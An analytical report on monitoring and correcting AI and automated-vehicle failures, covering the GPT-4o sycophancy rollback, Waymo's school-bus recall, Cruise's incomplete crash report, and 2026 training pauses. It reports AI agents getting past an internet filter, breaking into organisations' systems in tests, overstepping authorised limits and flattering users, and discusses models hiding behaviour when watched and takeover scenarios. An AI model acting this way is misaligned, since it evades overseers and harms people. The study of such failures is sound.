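OpenAI could roll back the model quickly largely because anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation and post an example. A rise in missed heart attacks at a hospital, by contrast, shows up only in statistics. OpenAI also had a working earlier version to restore.

Outsiders had more trouble finding the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and suggested that a difference between them might explain the behaviour. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night as an emergency measure, so the difference may have been part of the fix rather than the cause. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to training, which nobody outside the company could inspect.

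Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune that the company's Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

#### What OpenAI said it changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with behaviour such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to improve its automated tests, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update because it expected it to be minor, but said it would now announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

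These are sensible repairs. The rollback belongs at the fifth stage of adoption because hundreds of millions of people could see that the product changed. The new release rules are harder to verify. To verify them, an outsider would have to know of an update that OpenAI held back on testers' advice, and companies rarely publicise those.

User feedback both caused and revealed this fault. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at that moment, which is useful for a recipe but misleading when the user wants to be told to stop taking their medication. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer can keep that benefit and reduce the danger by using some kinds of feedback only for evaluation, never for training. For example, it might ask users a week later whether they still think the advice was good.

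### Crash reports from automated vehicles

OpenAI explained its mistake voluntarily, but companies that put automated vehicles on American roads have been required since 2021 to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named and served with it.

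The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving at least some of the time, as in a robotaxi. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay attentive throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before it. There are two deadlines:

- *Five days after the company has notice of the crash,* if somebody died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or if an air bag went off. For automated driving systems, a crash after which any vehicle needed towing also counts.
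- *The 15th of the following month,* for less serious crashes with an automated driving system. The damage must exceed $1,000, or the automated vehicle must have hit something or been the only vehicle involved.

A company has notice once it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. This is much stricter than California's SB 53, under which the reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. The penalties are also heavier. A company that withholds a report can owe $27,874 a day, and after 36 days the total would exceed SB 53's $1 million maximum. The limit for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

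NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. These are among the most useful items for understanding why a crash happened. The data also contain errors. NHTSA says on its public data page that companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse.

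NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that, under the 2025 amendment to its crash-reporting order, companies no longer file a monthly report when they have no crashes, or duplicate another company's report when they have nothing to add. The agency estimates that the remaining work takes 19,208 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs across the industry. After receiving 14 comments, it decided to leave the order unchanged for now, and it plans to make it a permanent regulation. Unless it does so, the reporting requirement ends in April 2028.

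The order worked as intended after an accident in Santa Monica, California. On 23 January 2026, a robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, struck a child near an elementary school. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an inquiry that month.

The order doesn't require companies to report near misses. Some commenters wanted to widen it, but NHTSA answered that near-miss reports would add to the burden, and that it also learns of problems from consumer complaints and the media. It had to rely on those sources in the autumn of 2025.

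### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo had no duty under the order to report a car that drove past one without hitting anyone, because no crash had occurred.

The timeline draws mainly on Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and on the Austin school district's counts in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

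| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues new driving software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known violation that Waymo links to the new software |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on every affected vehicle |
| 20 November | Austin's school district, which has counted 19 violations, asks Waymo to stop driving when children board and leave buses |
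| 1 December | Austin records its 20th violation |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

#### How the violations came to light

NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. It reasoned that other cases were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a million miles will occur about twice a week.

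The Atlanta case led Austin's school district to search footage from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* (2025). Cameras on the buses record any vehicle that passes an extended stop arm. The district had bought the cameras to catch human drivers, and they gave it a record that didn't depend on Waymo. Atlanta's schools found six more cases.

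Waymo's own monitoring detected the violation of 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, so after a car stopped for a school bus, the software could wrongly treat the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

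Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a fix and 56 days to finish installing it. The violations stemmed from a particular release, so Waymo might in principle have gone back to the software from before 20 August, as OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Waymo's recall report doesn't explain why it wrote a new version instead. The older software may have had faults that the August release fixed.

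#### What the recall added

On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop driving at the times the Austin school district had requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for it. Eight days later, Waymo decided to file a recall.

Waymo did not have to call in any cars, because it owns the whole fleet and had already updated it. The recall was still useful because it put the cause, the dates and the number of vehicles on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific claim to check later. Chatbot companies have no equivalent document to file when they correct a dangerous fault.

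Waymo refused to stop driving near schools at busy times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed a software update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. Waymo also told CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If so, replacing its trips with human-driven taxi rides for a few hours a day could have caused more injuries than it prevented.

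But the average over all driving is little evidence of how safe the software is in one situation where it had a known fault. The district asked for a narrow restriction, only until Waymo could show that its cars obeyed the law. A few months later, Waymo accepted a similar restriction over a different fault, which could make its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, and every affected car had these interim changes by 20 April 2026.

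#### Whether the fix worked

Early results from Waymo's software fix were poor. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics, 2025) reports that five of Austin's first 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since installation took until 17 November, but the 1 December violation happened after installation was complete. School Transportation News reported that the total had reached 24 by 20 January 2026, even though Waymo had run tests with the district's buses in December.

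Waymo appears to have repaired only one of several causes, since it linked just 12 citations to the August software, fewer than Austin alone had recorded by the time of the recall. A case that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating points to another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a message to a remote human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

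Better driving software could have prevented that mistake only if it stopped the car from relying on the answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point about the standard of human driving. The mistake also shows that a person in the loop can introduce an error that the machine had avoided.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened its new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin and Atlanta had recorded 26 violations by early December 2025, almost all from before Waymo finished the installation. If NHTSA is counting the same kind of event, at least as many must have happened afterwards.

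Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Austin alone had recorded more than one violation a week in the autumn of 2025, so several months of school without any would be very unlikely by chance. A change Waymo made in early 2026 may therefore have worked where the November update had not. However, the lack of citations is evidence of improvement only if cameras were catching violations and police were issuing citations, and NHTSA will have to check both.

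Regulators can also restrict where a system operates. The Albanian news site Albeu reports in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had entered sections closed for roadworks. Waymo had already recalled its software over the same problem in June. A single foreign report is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, this is a second case in which Waymo's first remedy was not enough.

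### Cruise's incomplete report

All of these corrections began with reasonably accurate information. But Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, withheld important information about a crash. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

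Cruise's staff had seen video of the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first two reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order. A reader of those reports would have concluded that someone else had caused the crash and the Cruise car could not have avoided it. The dragging came from a separate fault in how the software responded after a collision, and the same thing could have happened to someone else.

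California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging either, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change what they did after a crash.

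The penalties came much later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision for at least two years. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Including a smaller state fine, the total was about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage, because it could no longer run its service in its main city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

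A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had meant to show officials the dragging by playing the video in meetings. They didn't mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video. A written report that has to describe the whole event makes such a detail harder to omit. The order gave NHTSA grounds to punish the omission, whereas SB 53 requires only a short description of an incident.

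### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026 without an order from a regulator. The pauses mainly affected training and testing, so they did not correct a product as the GPT-4o rollback did. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's August post about its security efforts, and reports by Reuters, Axios and Press Trust of India.

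| Developer | What set it off | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities, the top level on OpenAI's scale | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls; some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; the largest planned training run | OpenAI started the large run on 28 August and began to release Astra on 3 September |
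| Anthropic, summer | The discovery that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests | Cybersecurity tests by outside firms; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Anthropic added software that blocks suspicious actions in tests and in riskier training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past a filter on internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot | The training run, then other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards |

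AP gives a different reason for the September pause, namely that agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Both reasons could be true, since OpenAI disclosed the two matters at about the same time. The press described a pause in training, but OpenAI's wording also included "inference", which ordinarily means any running of a model and could cover customers' use.

The companies have said more about why they stopped than about the evidence that led them to resume. OpenAI restarted its large training run two days after METR and Redwood published their analysis of the Hugging Face breach. That analysis did not assess OpenAI's repairs, so it could not have shown that restarting was safe. Anthropic can cite a specific new safeguard, the blocking software, but it might not catch an incident like the false murder tip.

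Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted the run, an agent got past the internet filter, so the August measures had not fully contained the company's agents. OpenAI responded much better this time. It stopped the run and published a report within about five days, whereas it had taken 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. After releasing a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 despite its testers' feeling that something was off, OpenAI had promised to let faults in behaviour block a release. It did so with Astra, although the 2026 tests gave it much stronger evidence than the testers' doubts had in 2025.

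A developer that pauses loses time to its competitors, and it alone decides when the danger has passed. It could make that decision easier to check by publishing a condition for resuming, such as 10,000 trials in a sealed copy of the training environment with no agent getting out. By the rule of three, that result would mean with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the agents behaved in the trials as they do in training.

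## Testing whether monitoring works, and the objections to relying on it

Monitoring is harder to test than a repair. A developer can test a repair by recreating the failure that led to it, but nobody has a list of the incidents that monitoring missed. Six measures would help, and the table lists each with the closest thing to a published figure.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Closest public figure |
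|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents captured | Incidents found, divided by all that happened | In the Hugging Face investigation, outsiders estimated that their transcripts covered well over 95% of activity on one message board |
| Detection lag | Time from the event to its discovery | 72 days for the false murder tip |
| Reporting lag | Time from discovery to telling the people who need to know | 29 days for the Medicare breach |
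| Correction lag | Time from the report to a working repair | About two days for the GPT-4o rollback |
| Share of alarms that are real | Real alarms, divided by all alarms | Companies hold the records. OpenAI's staff, for example, have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false |
| Share of findings that led to a change | Findings followed by a documented change, divided by all findings | The NTSB and GAO publish what became of each recommendation they make, mostly on subjects other than AI |

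These lags come from single cases that became public, so they don't show how a company's monitoring usually performs. Averages would be more useful, but they can also mislead. In 2026, Anthropic searched old test records and found incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. If the company had been publishing its average detection lag, the figure would have risen just as its monitoring improved. A company that never searched would have had a shorter average, because the incidents it missed would not have been counted. Detection lag therefore means little without an estimate of the share of incidents detected.

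A company can also raise the share of alarms that are real by ignoring every doubtful one, but it will then miss more incidents. Finding out whether an alarm was real can take a long time. A hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a patient its triage tool rated as routine was seriously ill. Rao and colleagues cite research that found the correct answers needed for such checks are often delayed, costly or unavailable once a system is in use.

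Participants in NIST's workshops named two further problems. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people are pressured to improve it. If staff bonuses depended on the share of findings that led to a change, staff might record only the faults that were easy to fix. The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data are plentiful. The hospital might track its tool's speed every minute, because those figures are easy to collect, and rarely check whether the ratings were right.

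### Estimating how many incidents nobody found

An operator can directly measure its monitors' capture rate by planting incidents. If a developer secretly inserts 50 forbidden actions into its agents' logs and its monitors flag 40, the capture rate is 80%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The federal guidance of October 2026 tells operators to validate their monitors, and this method takes little effort. But developers can only plant failures they have thought of, and few would have anticipated an agent inventing evidence in a murder case.

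Capture–recapture uses real incidents to estimate the total. Biologists count fish this way: they mark a catch, release it, and see what share of a later catch carries marks. In an invented year, database A lists 80 AI incidents, database B lists 50, and 20 appear in both. Database A therefore contains 20 of B's 50 incidents, or 40%. If A is just as likely to contain any other incident, its 80 entries are 40% of the total, which gives

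80 × 50 / 20 = 200 incidents.

Together the databases found 80 + 50 − 20 = 110 incidents, or 55% of the estimated total. That estimate is rough because the overlap is small. The usual 95% range for the total is about 140 to 250 incidents, so the databases may have found between 44% and 78% of them.

The bigger problem is that real databases often draw on the same news. Suppose 400 incidents happened, newspapers covered 200 of them, and both databases work from newspapers. If A finds 40% of the covered incidents and B finds 25%, then A lists 80, B lists 50, and about 20 will appear in both by chance. The formula again gives 200, but that is now only the number of incidents in the news. Together, the databases list 110 of the 400 incidents that happened, or 27.5%.

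Some pairs of databases are useless for this purpose. The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would make the database look complete. Company filings are also a poor second list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what companies had disclosed to US investors, but it matched them by type of risk, so a company that had mentioned a kind of risk could be matched to an incident it never described.

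Researchers also have to decide which entries describe the same event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor sometimes includes articles that combine several events, and that the AI Incident Database occasionally groups related events under one title. If a researcher missed five of the 20 matches in the invented example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of the databases for misreported and misclassified incidents, which would reduce such errors.

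Comparing a company's own records with a source outside its control works better. Waymo's monitoring and the cameras on Austin's school buses used different means to record cars illegally passing a bus. Someone with both sets of records could estimate how many violations neither had recorded, at least for buses with cameras.

### What each day of delay costs

In another invented case, a benefits agency's chatbot wrongly tells 100 people a day that they don't qualify for help. The agency takes 30 days to notice and another 15 to report the fault to the company that built the chatbot, which fixes it in 5. The fault harms

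100 × (30 + 15 + 5) = 5,000 people.

If the agency had checked a sample of answers every few days and noticed the fault after 3 days, 100 × (3 + 15 + 5) = 2,300 people would have received the wrong answer. An instant fix would have spared only 500 people. Even if reporting and fixing the fault had both been instant, 3,000 people would have received the wrong answer before the agency noticed, so the agency should work on detection first.

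It could reduce the harm further by switching the chatbot off as soon as it detects the problem. Detection in 3 days would then limit the harm to 300 people, although others would lose a service that had been giving them correct answers.

Early detection matters even more if use is growing. If the chatbot misled 100 people on the first day and the daily number doubled every ten days, it would mislead about 43,000 people during a 50-day delay and about 5,500 during a 23-day delay.

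### The case for learning from deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely heavily on this kind of correction in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They recommend early-warning systems, adverse-event reporting and whistleblower protection because these would help however AI develops.

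Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting models will become less effective as more people can build them. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues propose a continuous cycle in which society assesses the risks, chooses and implements responses, and measures whether they work. For example, a company could defend against AI-written phishing emails by hiding its staff's contact details, training staff to recognise fraud, and planting false documents on its servers to make stolen files less useful.

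Learning from deployment works as a safeguard only if harms appear early and people can see them, trace them to AI, and reverse them. Neither group sets out these premises as a list.

#### Early failures as a warning

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, people will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

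The events of 2026 only partly support this. The Hugging Face breach exposed a serious fault before it caused a disaster, and developers improved their monitoring afterwards. But OpenAI's agents got internet access by breaking out of a test, not because anyone had judged them reliable enough to have it, so caution about granting access didn't protect Hugging Face. Criminals also use AI without waiting for it to prove reliable. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

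*AI is not normal technology* objects more broadly that even if AI's first effects arrive gradually, AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think early failures are a poor guide to the most dangerous systems. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the period before AI could kill everyone from the period after. Safety methods have to work in the later period even though researchers can only test them in the earlier one.

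They compare this to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. They add that researchers can't solve this problem by tricking a weaker AI into thinking it could take over, because an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that sees a real opportunity.

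Several researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have argued that people can learn a great deal from early failures. A reader quotes their earlier remarks in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to be very informative. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, and Joe Carlsmith notes that people learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Another comment objects that these lessons may not be enough, just as a painter who sells a few paintings may not earn enough for the rent.

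*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't look like a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. A comment on the post replies that gradual progress doesn't help if people still have to apply lessons from survivable failures to one they wouldn't survive.

Both sides accept that early failures teach something, but they disagree about how far the lessons carry over to more capable systems. To collect some evidence on this, developers could use incidents with one model to predict how the next will fail, and publish the predictions before testing it. If the predictions were often wrong, developers would have a good reason to slow down. Accurate predictions would be reassuring about the next model, but much less so about one that could defeat its operators.

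#### Hidden behaviour and slow harms

People can learn only from failures they can see, and a system that behaves differently when watched could hide its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers already test for. They argue that AI will also get better at detecting deception, and that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals.

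That advantage belongs mainly to the developer. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Outside evaluators would therefore need to see training data as well as transcripts.

A developer can also test whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched. It could give the agent the same task many times, mention monitoring in half of the runs, and secretly record all of them. If the agent broke rules in 1% of the runs that mentioned monitoring and 5% of the others, the developer would know that its ordinary figures understated how often the agent breaks rules when it thinks it is unwatched. Equal rates would prove less, because the agent might have suspected monitoring in every run.

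Paeth and colleagues note that some harms stay hidden even without deception, because nobody can observe them in any one person. For example, suppose 10% of pupils normally fail an exam, but 11% fail if they revise with an AI tutor. Among 20,000 pupils who use it, the tutor causes about 200 extra failures, but no parent or teacher can tell which ones.

An incident database would never reveal this, but an experiment could. If a school system gave the tutor to 20,000 pupils chosen at random and compared them with 20,000 others, a difference of one percentage point would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With 1,000 pupils in each group, chance could easily produce it. Detecting slow harms therefore requires large comparisons, which organisations have to plan before everyone is using the system.

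#### Tracing harm to an AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attribution is often difficult. After a car crash, investigators can usually work out whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect, and others will resemble social media. Bernardi and colleagues consider AI's role in causing harm far more indirect and diffuse than that of cigarettes, and society took decades to act on smoking even after its dangers were widely understood.

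Companies can more easily tell whether a feature is causing complaints if they introduce it in some places before others. If complaints rise only where people have the feature, it is a likely cause. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release mainly because it gives society time to adapt, but it would also allow this comparison. The comparison works less well if people can easily get the same feature from a competitor.

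#### Harm that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky uses the example of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in 1976. When its battery began to fail six years later, engineers could still send it new software, but a faulty update disrupted the pointing of its antenna and they permanently lost contact. Operators of an AI system likewise need a way to correct it that neither the system nor a bad repair can disable.

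Some harm also happens too fast for anyone to intervene. If an agent copies a hospital's patient records in two hours, cutting detection from 30 days to 3 doesn't protect any of the records, though it may still help the hospital warn patients. Bernardi and colleagues, who support learning from deployment, acknowledge that some damage could be permanent if it continues unchecked even briefly. Their example is mass job losses leading to social instability, which would be much harder to repair than the initial job losses.

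Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI will cause human extinction, the worst irreversible harm. Lawfare calls the pair's thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the pair's book for lacking evidence, though they are also defending their own work against people who say it will destroy the world.

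Lack of evidence about extinction risk is a weak reason to rely on monitoring alone, because much smaller harms can't be undone either. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again or recall a model's weights once they have spread. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that would help, such as giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible where possible, and adding circuit breakers that stop it automatically at a set limit. Developers have to build these in before deployment, because adding them after an incident wouldn't undo the harm.

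Resilience also depends on institutions that may not be ready. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks. They doubt that the US government is currently good at necessary work such as funding defences, coordinating agencies and spreading warnings quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

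### The costs of monitoring

One objection to monitoring is that it can put users under surveillance. Stein and colleagues point out that people expect their use of AI to be private. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details in an incident report could identify the user even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing. To reduce this risk, a regulator could receive the exact time and publish only the month.

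Narayanan and Kapoor also object to surveillance that gives a chatbot access to someone's search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. They would rely more on defences outside the chatbot, such as email filters that catch phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Deciding how long to keep logs is harder, because investigators sometimes need them months later. A company could delete conversations after 90 days but keep a record of its agents' actions for a year. Investigators could then prove that an agent had submitted a form, but might not find out why.

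*Burdens on small firms.* Much of the cost of monitoring is the same for firms of any size. If a basic system costs $500,000 a year, that is 5% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 million, but 0.001% for one with $50 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against making model developers responsible for risks they can't foresee in particular uses of their models.

Size thresholds are one way to limit the burden on small firms. Stein and colleagues mention that some duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. But size is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. A fairer rule would excuse small firms from reporting regular statistics but not serious incidents, and would let them use logs their cloud host already keeps.

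One objection is that monitoring can produce too many trivial reports. NHTSA gave the extra burden as a reason not to require near-miss reports from operators of automated vehicles. A hypothetical authority that receives 100 reports a day but can read only 20 would have a backlog of 4,000 after 50 working days. If staff read reports in order, a new one, however serious, would then wait another 200 working days.

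The authority could ask companies to report serious incidents at once and minor ones as monthly totals, as NHTSA sets different deadlines for different crashes. It should also read a random sample of the minor reports in full, because companies have an incentive to describe serious incidents as minor.

One objection is that reporting can take the place of prevention. A company that reports every incident on time may still be selling a dangerous product. Derek Thompson, the journalist Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to, thinks AI's risks justify government limits on what companies may release. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want researchers to stop advancing frontier AI.

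Kapoor and Narayanan reply that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting release gains little time. They also point out that the US government tried to restrict encryption and eventually gave up, and that the restrictions could have held back online banking and shopping. Bernardi and colleagues take a middle position, treating adaptation as a complement to safeguards on the models themselves.

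A few months can be valuable if hospitals and power companies use them to repair their systems, so the two approaches are more compatible than the dispute makes them appear. Regulators could also link reporting to prevention. After a serious incident, for example, they could bar a developer from resuming the activity until it shows that a new control blocks the same failure.

Incident counts alone can't show whether such controls work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents' failures, warns that companies seldom report when their controls work. If a developer reports three break-ins but not the attempts it blocked, outsiders can't tell whether it blocked three or 3,000.
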